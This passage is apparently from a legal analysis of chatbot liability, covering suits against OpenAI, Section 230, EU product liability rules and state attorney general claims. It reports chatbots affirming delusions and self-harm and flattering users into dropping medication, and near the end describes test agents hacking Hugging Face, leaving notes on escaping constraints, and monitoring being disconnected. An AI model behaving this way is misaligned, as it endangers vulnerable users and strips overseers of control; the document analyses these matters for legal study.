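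One of the lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that conversations about Greek philosophy had convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Under Conway's distinction in Garcia, a claim that ChatGPT should not discuss Stoicism with a teenager is about ideas, while a claim that it should have responded differently once Mathias wrote about suicide is about a safeguard.

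Two other claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation caused psychosis from which they are now recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). OpenAI can dispute whether psychosis counts as the physical injury that product liability law generally requires.

OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal. Conway's ruling in Garcia treated Character.AI as a product, but social media litigation in California offers OpenAI some support. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against the platforms but let a negligence claim continue. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland hearing similar cases considered the platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims.

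If Schulman follows Kuhl, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still pursue negligence, which would require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. The coordination order assigns review of the cases to the First Appellate District. A published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout California, which makes JCCP 5431 more likely than Garcia to produce a lasting rule.

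Murphy's order decided none of these questions and set no trial date.

### Lyons: one killing and two lawsuits

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for several months. Both estates have sued OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco, and its case is now part of JCCP 5431. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on 29 December 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT's replies confirmed his beliefs that he was not mentally ill, that people he knew wanted to assassinate him, and that his mother was trying to kill him.

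OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case in favour of the state one. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal judge defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one, and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

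The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective, but Seeborg explained why two suits over the same conversations might end differently. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a design that encourages delusions and self-harm does not necessarily encourage violence against others, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other.

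General awareness that a model could be harmful may therefore not be enough for a failure-to-warn claim. Evidence that OpenAI knew some users became suicidal would help Lyons more than the bank. The bank would want to find internal reports of users whose delusions had turned against a particular person.

### The Florida State University shooting

Adams never took part in the conversations that allegedly led to her death. The same is true of the victims of the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died in the attack is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

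OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported.

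In some ways her case is stronger than the Raines'. Her husband never accepted terms of use, didn't misuse the product and had no chance to protect himself. California and Florida courts have long let bystanders sue over defective products, as when a car's faulty brakes injure a pedestrian.

Causation is much harder to prove, because the gunman chose to kill. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal chain between a product and an injury, unless the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it. OpenAI can also argue that the gunman could have found the same information elsewhere. The widow would need to show that the chatbot made the attack more likely or more deadly than a search engine would have. The bank's argument for causation is more direct, since it alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the delusion that made Soelberg see his mother as an enemy.

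Her claim also involves a different kind of warning: a call to the police, which might have helped her husband. A label on ChatGPT would not have helped him because he was not using it. American law rarely requires anyone to report a dangerous person. The best-known exception is a 1976 California decision, Tarasoff, which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991, and a chatbot company has a more distant relationship with its users than a therapist has with a patient.

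OpenAI's monitoring could strengthen the case for holding it liable. In August 2025, four months after the shooting, the company said that human reviewers read conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. A company that takes on such a task can become liable for doing it carelessly. If reviewers see a specific threat and do nothing, the company could no longer argue that it did not know. But a rule based only on actual knowledge would give companies a reason not to monitor conversations. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would have detected, though developers would then have reason to read more private conversations and report more users, including innocent ones.

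### Section 230

OpenAI's answer in Raine also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a defamatory review on a website, the victim can sue the reviewer but generally not the site. The protection also covers many claims other than defamation, and lets companies end a suit before they have to hand over internal records.

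A company must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. ChatGPT probably meets the first condition, so the dispute is about the other two.

One argument for protection is that a model learns from text that other people wrote and answers a prompt that the user wrote, so it is a more elaborate version of a search engine, which also selects and rearranges other people's material. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from web pages, and have generally protected neutral tools that respond the same way to whatever users enter. A more practical argument is that Congress wanted to spare online services from checking an enormous volume of material, and no company could check every chatbot reply in advance.

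The main argument against protection rests on the statute's definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer that trains and tunes a model appears to be at least partly responsible for sentences that did not exist until the model generated them. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the housing site Roommates.com lost its protection for a questionnaire that required users to state discriminatory preferences, because the site had helped develop the unlawful content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect text an AI generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have taken the same view.

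The case against Section 230 protection is stronger for the replies at issue in Raine. When a chatbot quotes a web page accurately and links to it, the information largely comes from someone else. A summary is a less clear case, especially if the model introduces an error. A personal reply to a distressed teenager, drawing on details from his earlier conversations, has no other author, so if Section 230 covered it, the family would have nobody to sue over the words. The teenager's prompt does not change this, because prompting a chatbot does not make him the author of its reply.

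Claims about design may avoid Section 230. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The claim concerned Snap's own feature and did not depend on what anyone posted. Kuhl reasoned similarly when she let the negligence claim against social media companies proceed. As she recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), the claim included "several theories of breach of duty" that Section 230 did not bar. She also acknowledged that some allegations could amount to blaming the companies for publishing other people's content.

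That was a difficulty in the social media cases, where the dangerous material often came from other users. It is a smaller one for the Raines, who allege that OpenAI's product produced the harmful words. Their complaints about memory, age checks and testing would still stand even if some of ChatGPT's replies counted as other people's information.

Section 230 also fits awkwardly with the free speech defence that Character Technologies raised in Garcia. The more a developer emphasises its editorial control over a model to claim First Amendment protection for its own expression, the weaker its claim that someone else supplied the text, which Section 230 requires. A federal appeals court relied on this tension in a 2024 ruling against TikTok, holding that Section 230 does not cover recommendations that count as the platform's own speech. A defendant may still plead both defences as alternatives,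 or rely on its users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did.

### What evidence has become public

A suit that gets past these early defences gives the claimants access to the company's internal records. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a company may have to disclose much about its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even if it eventually wins on the law. In the OpenAI cases, those records would include test results for each version of GPT-4o and messages about the launch date.

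Much of what is public so far came from outside that process. The Raines found the conversations on Adam's devices. They took the test scores from OpenAI's publications and relied on press reports and former employees for the account of the shortened testing.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but it is unclear where these figures came from. The parents filed the complaint before OpenAI had to hand over any records, so the figures may come from running his messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, they would show that OpenAI had technology that could detect the danger, but not that the system flagged the messages at the time or that an employee saw the flags. OpenAI's internal logs could show whether either happened.

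OpenAI published on its website, not in court, both its admission about long conversations and its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The admission came on the day the Raines sued and the estimate two months later, which suggests that the lawsuits and the publicity around them helped prompt both. In September 2025 the company introduced parental controls, one of the measures the Raines had asked for.

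The most important evidence in Raine, Adam's chat transcripts, is still not public. OpenAI argued that the complaint had quoted them selectively and gave them to the court under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the chatbot's more than 100 referrals to help with the rest of the conversations, or see what it wrote immediately after each one.

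## The European Union's product liability rules for software

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and the families suing OpenAI must get past several early defences before they see its internal records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) addresses both problems by making software a product and giving claimants a way to obtain a company's evidence. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps liability strict. Member states may not adopt tougher or weaker rules except where the directive allows it.

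The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December" in May. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before 9 December 2026.

That cut-off is hard to apply to chatbots because developers change them constantly. Under the new directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. In general, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or changes the danger. A developer that puts a much more capable model behind an existing chatbot in 2027 might come under the new rules, while one that only corrects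 a few errors would not.

### Software, information and open source

The directive applies to software whether a company supplies it on a device or as a cloud service, and whether or not users pay. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Some of these details come from the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which guide courts but do not bind them on their own.

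According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The EU's highest court took a similar view of print in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper Krone. A health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

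A claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot produces its advice by running. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a chatbot better than an e-book. This seems the better reading, because the directive would otherwise do little about AI systems that output only text. But courts have yet to decide the question, and an adverse ruling could defeat a claim at the start. The question resembles Judge Conway's distinction in Garcia between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it.

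The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a program online is not liable, but a company that builds the program into its own product is liable for the program's defects. The exemption does not apply if the supplier provides the software in exchange for money, or for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial developer that lets anyone download a model free of charge. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a business could rely on it even for a free tool on its own website.

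### When software is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. This is closer to the American consumer-expectation test than to the risk-utility test, and the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. The court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, considering all the circumstances. Several of those listed in the directive matter for chatbots:

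- The court considers how the company presents the product and how people can be expected to use it, including predictable misuse by groups such as children.
- It considers the effect of any ability to learn or gain new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- Mandatory safety requirements count, including those on cybersecurity.
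- The court also looks at recalls and other safety interventions by the company or a public authority, although these do not create a presumption of a defect.
- If the company intends the product for a particular group, the court takes that group's needs into account.

A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the banner that satisfied Italy's competition authority in the DeepSeek case would not be a complete defence to an injury claim.

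Releasing a better version of a product does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. If the Raines were suing under these rules, they could not win merely by showing that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

The word "entitled" leaves judges a good deal of discretion. A developer can argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect perfect answers. A court could accept that and still find that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide.

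### Who is liable, and for how long

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either company. A person injured by a deployer's chatbot could therefore also sue the developer. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the deployer's product, which might include the deployer's system instructions.

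If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A business does not become a manufacturer merely by using a chatbot in its own work. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and remains responsible for mistakes in them.

No company can limit this liability in its terms of service. A court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

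Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive removes this defence for software that is still within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. A developer that launches a safe model and later makes it dangerous by retuning it therefore cannot use the safety of the original version as a defence. The same applies if the danger comes from a missing safety update, although the directive does not itself require companies to provide updates.

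A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and according to the recitals, this can include creating new documents. The law firm survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) calls the disclosure rules a significant change in countries that traditionally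 gave claimants little access to an opponent's files. Defendants can also ask for evidence, which in a chatbot case could include the user's other conversations.

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive tells courts to presume the defect or the causal link in some cases. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

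A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. This presumption is especially relevant to AI. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

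The value of this presumption will vary between countries. German courts usually demand near certainty, so having to show only that a defect is likely would be a real help to claimants. Irish courts require only that a fact be more probable than not, which may be nearly the same as showing that a defect is likely. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that.

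### The harms covered and the undiscoverable defect

The rules cover death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as medically certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. A certified diagnosis would therefore largely settle whether psychosis counts as an injury, a question that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works face in their American suits.

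People can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they did not use for work. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old 500-euro deductible for property damage. If an AI agent deleted someone's family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them.

Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, and companies cannot claim at all. The rules would therefore not cover Jake Moffatt's lost refund or most complaints about false statements, though other laws may.

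A company can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. For a chatbot that the developer can still update, the relevant period extends beyond the launch, so later research can defeat this defence. Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

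This defence will rarely help with known defects, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. DeepSeek's argument that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations would not be enough, since the whole industry knows about them. The defence would help a developer whose model behaved in a new way that no existing test could have revealed.

### An invented claim

Suppose a German company launches a health chatbot under its own brand in February 2027, using an American developer's model. Marta, who has bipolar disorder and has been stable on lithium for years, tells the chatbot that she feels well and wants to stop taking the drug. The chatbot congratulates her on listening to her body, but does not mention that stopping suddenly can lead to a relapse or suggest that she talk to her doctor. She stops that day, and three weeks later she is in hospital with a manic episode.

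Marta first has to show that the directive applies. She can easily prove the launch date and the commercial supply, but the company will argue that the chatbot's reply was information and not a product. If that argument fails, her psychiatrist's diagnosis establishes the damage. Worry or embarrassment after a bad conversation would not have been enough. She can claim for treatment and lost income, while compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

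To prove a defect, she would argue that people are entitled to expect a health chatbot to warn them about stopping such a drug. A line telling users to consult a doctor would not settle the question in the company's favour. The company would have a stronger defence if tests showed that the chatbot gives the right warning in 99 out of 100 similar conversations. A car whose brakes failed once in every 100 uses would plainly be defective, but courts have no established standard for chatbots.

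Marta needs the test results, the system instructions and the logs. The transcript and her medical records should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. However, the order covers only evidence the defendant has, and the German company may know little about how the American developer tuned the model, so she should sue both. If either refuses to comply, the court will presume that its product was defective.

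The claim is probably most likely to fail on causation. Marta had already wanted to stop, and people with bipolar disorder sometimes relapse while taking their medication. She can argue that the court should presume causation because a relapse is the typical result of a chatbot's failure to warn about stopping lithium. The company could rebut this with an earlier message from her saying she had already thrown the tablets away. Even without such evidence, she might have to show that a proper warning would likely have changed her mind.

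The defence for undiscoverable defects should fail, because researchers have long known that chatbots flatter users and give bad medical advice. But the court could reduce her compensation if it finds she was careless to stop without asking her doctor.

### Which countries have passed laws

EU directives work mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing those that implement this directive is also 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

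Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Nicolas (2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is unlikely to have its law ready in time. According to Januschewsky, its justice ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, but by 4 December parliament's website showed no government bill.

The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the old national law stays in force, and courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The injured person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

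### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include losses that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination or lost money. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. It would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new form of strict liability.

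The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. National governments had shown little interest, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people questioned whether it was needed when the revised product liability rules would already cover software. According to Euronews (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members of the European Parliament that the EU should fully implement its AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, before proposing more rules. Industry groups welcomed the decision.

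Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He predicted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* that it would leave a "fragmented patchwork" of 27 national legal systems that would burden small European companies. Virkkunen also invoked fragmentation, arguing that member states would have applied the directive differently. That argument supports choosing a regulation over a directive, but it does not explain why no common rule would be better.

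The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

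Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. Regulators can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the people the developer harmed. The product liability directive provides compensation, but only to individuals, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an agent being tested damaged a business's computers, the business would have to sue under national law and would lack the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal offered.

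### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would also classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue.

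The bill would be easier on deployers than the EU rules. A deployer could be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay. In Europe, a company that sells a chatbot under its own name remains liable alongside the developer. The bill would be harsher on timing, because it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

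Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. It had not become law by 3 August. On that date, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the AI bills it follows as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

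## Nine American states against OpenAI over safety claims

A person seeking compensation under product liability law has to connect their injury to the product, but an attorney general suing over deceptive claims often does not. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

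The eight October suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. No single judge can take over cases from nine state court systems the way one did with the families' suits in California. OpenAI may therefore win in one state and lose in another over complaints with much the same text.

### What OpenAI said and what it knew

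All nine states accuse OpenAI of assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe when the company knew of serious harms. Florida's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a state UDAP law whose test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's.

Florida does not need to prove knowledge to show deception, but knowledge matters for civil penalties, which can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. As evidence, Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The report shows that OpenAI knew of the danger, but OpenAI can answer that it published a warning. Florida can reply that parents do not read technical reports, and that the advertisements it cites did not mention this risk.

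A false statement must also be specific enough for a reasonable person to rely on it, and several of the assurances in the complaint come close to puffery.

OpenAI claimed on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida argues that the free version had no age check, and that the parental controls introduced in September 2025 work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. It also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

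The words "by default" make this claim checkable. A default applies without anyone changing a setting, so the state can ask what protection a 14-year-old gets on opening the free version. If OpenAI cannot tell that the user is a teenager, the teenager gets only the safeguards that apply to everyone. OpenAI can argue that "helps" is a weaker promise than "keeps" and that any working safeguard makes the sentence literally true, but a parent would probably expect more than that.

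Timing could be a bigger problem for Florida. The researchers published their results in August 2025, before the parental controls existed, and OpenAI said the following month that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. The state would need evidence about the version available when OpenAI made the claim.

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of the phrase "Built with safety in mind" and the reply "Not so." According to Orlando Weekly, the phrase came from ChatGPT's page on parental controls. Florida's main evidence against this claim is the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o, which the Raines also cite. But the phrase describes an intention, and OpenAI could defend it by showing that it did a fair amount of safety work. On its own, the phrase is probably puffery. Florida could still use it as part of the overall impression the page gave, since the test would be how a reasonable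 parent understood the page.

Florida disputes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" by citing the company's promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a "superalignment" team. The team worked on how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. According to the complaint, it received 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, who led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

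A specific percentage is easier to disprove than a mission statement, but OpenAI's promise was narrower than the complaint suggests. In July 2023, OpenAI offered 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI's records could show whether it was on course to keep the promise, but Florida takes its figures from a New Yorker article.

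The state would still have trouble showing that the promise was material to consumers, because few people choose a chatbot for its maker's research budget. Florida does not list the promise among the deceptive statements, but uses it as evidence that the talk of safety was hollow. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits also cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Those ratings may be more useful to the states, since parents consult them when deciding what their child may install.

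Florida makes a similar argument about reliability. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and the state counters with examples of invented court cases and bad tax advice, and with a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45 percent of their answers. That study covered several companies' assistants, and a court might treat such a sweeping slogan as puffery. OpenAI also made a much more precise claim, that its ChatGPT agent beat humans by a significant margin on realistic data science tasks. Florida quotes this claim, which would be the easiest to test, but offers no evidence about data science.

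Finally, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate. The most promising basis for this claim is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on testing models for catastrophic risks, because it describes specific procedures. According to the complaint, the framework required extensive evaluation, including by outside auditors, for high-risk systems. But OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk, so the state would have to prove either that the rating was wrong or that some other commitment applied. Florida also alleges that Altman wrongly assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4. In 2023, according to the complaint, he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers thought a new model needed no safety review, a statement that surprised the general counsel. These allegations could help prove what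 Altman knew, but false statements made inside the company do not deceive consumers.

### Why no single conversation has to be tied to an injury

The Raines must prove that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in their son's death. For its deception claim, Florida must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. The violation occurs when the company makes the statement, whether or not a user is later harmed. The court can then impose penalties and order the company to stop.

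This changes the evidence required. A family needs a full chat history, medical records and an expert who can say what would have happened without the chatbot, while the state needs the advertisements, proof of how people understood them, and OpenAI's test results. Florida describes several deaths and killings, but for this claim they illustrate the risks that OpenAI allegedly concealed. If OpenAI showed that one of the users had been suicidal for years, the state would lose that example, but its claim would still stand.

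Some defences are also ineffective against consumer protection claims. A user's breach of the terms of service does not defeat a claim that the advertising misled the user's parents. Section 230 does not shield OpenAI from liability for advertisements it wrote itself, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service does not matter either, because Florida's statute covers both.

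The drawback is that a deception claim targets what the company says. If Florida won on that claim alone, OpenAI might comply by deleting a slogan and adding a warning, without changing the model. Deception claims could also discourage companies from talking about safety, since a company that promises nothing has less to defend. Florida's claim that OpenAI failed to warn about dangers partly addresses this problem, because silence about a serious known risk can also be deceptive. But only the claims about ChatGPT's design could directly force OpenAI to make it safer.

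### Florida's other claims

Florida brings ten claims in all, and several of them would require more proof than the deception claim.

In its unfairness claim, Florida objects to design choices, such as the lack of adequate age checks and features that encourage compulsive use. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI said anything false, but one of the tests it cites requires weighing harms against benefits, as the FTC's test does. The complaint asserts that the harms outweigh the benefits without seriously discussing what millions of Floridians use ChatGPT for. Some of its evidence of injury is also weak. The claim of cognitive decline rests partly on an MIT experiment that measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays, which cannot establish lasting damage.

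A related claim of *unconscionability* concerns grossly one-sided terms that users had no real chance to negotiate. The claim is a poor fit because Florida's complaint is mostly about ChatGPT's behaviour and does not identify a particular term that unreasonably favours OpenAI.

*Children's data.* The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires an online service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A service aimed at a general audience has this duty only if it actually knows it is collecting a child's information. Florida infers that OpenAI knows this from widespread reports that young children use chatbots. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users must be children is different from knowing which ones are. Florida argues that violating COPPA is also an unfair practice under state law; it does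 not sue under COPPA directly. Montana is among the states in the October group that bring claims under their own privacy laws.

*Negligence, product liability and fraud.* Causation matters again here because Florida is claiming damages for injuries to its residents. The injured person would normally bring these claims, but Uthmeier argues that the attorney general may bring them in the public interest. The state says ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and it counts human extinction among those dangers, citing OpenAI's own warnings that AI could cause it. A court is unlikely to award damages for that risk, since nobody has suffered the injury. The product liability claims also face OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. The company has repeated that argument in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not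 Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

*Public nuisance* is an old doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that harms the community's health or safety, and make those responsible pay to repair the harm. States have used it against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Florida would have to persuade its courts to take a broader view. If it succeeded, the court could order OpenAI to change its conduct and fund measures against the harm.

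### Altman as a defendant

Florida names Altman in every claim except fraud. Running a company does not by itself make someone liable for what the company does, so the state alleges that he personally took part. According to the complaint, Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. He also made the statement about Ph.D. experts.

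Other allegations are much less relevant. Several pages of the complaint cover Altman's first company, his departure from the investment firm Y Combinator and his dismissal by the OpenAI board in 2023. Courts generally do not allow evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted the same way on another occasion. These passages may explain why Florida distrusts Altman, but they do not show that he misled anyone who used ChatGPT.

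If Florida wins a judgment against Altman, he could owe penalties himself, and an injunction could bind him even if he left OpenAI. Florida first has to establish that its courts have jurisdiction over a California resident.

### Iowa's claim over agent testing

The October suits concern both conversations with ChatGPT and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count follows from a letter that an Iowa-led group of attorneys general sent on 4 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

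The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes reports of earlier warning signs. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In other tests, the monitoring systems had been disconnected. People familiar with the company's practices said it often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

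The count is harder to fit within consumer protection law than the claims about advertising. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act covers unfair and deceptive practices "in connection with" the sale or advertisement of goods and services. An internal test is not a sale, and the company whose systems the agents entered was not acting as an OpenAI customer in it. If Iowa relies on that act, it could argue that OpenAI tests agents in order to sell them, or that OpenAI's assurances of safety misled customers about how it ran the tests. The second argument is closer to ordinary deception law, but it would again challenge the assurances rather than the tests.

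### The Meta cases as a model

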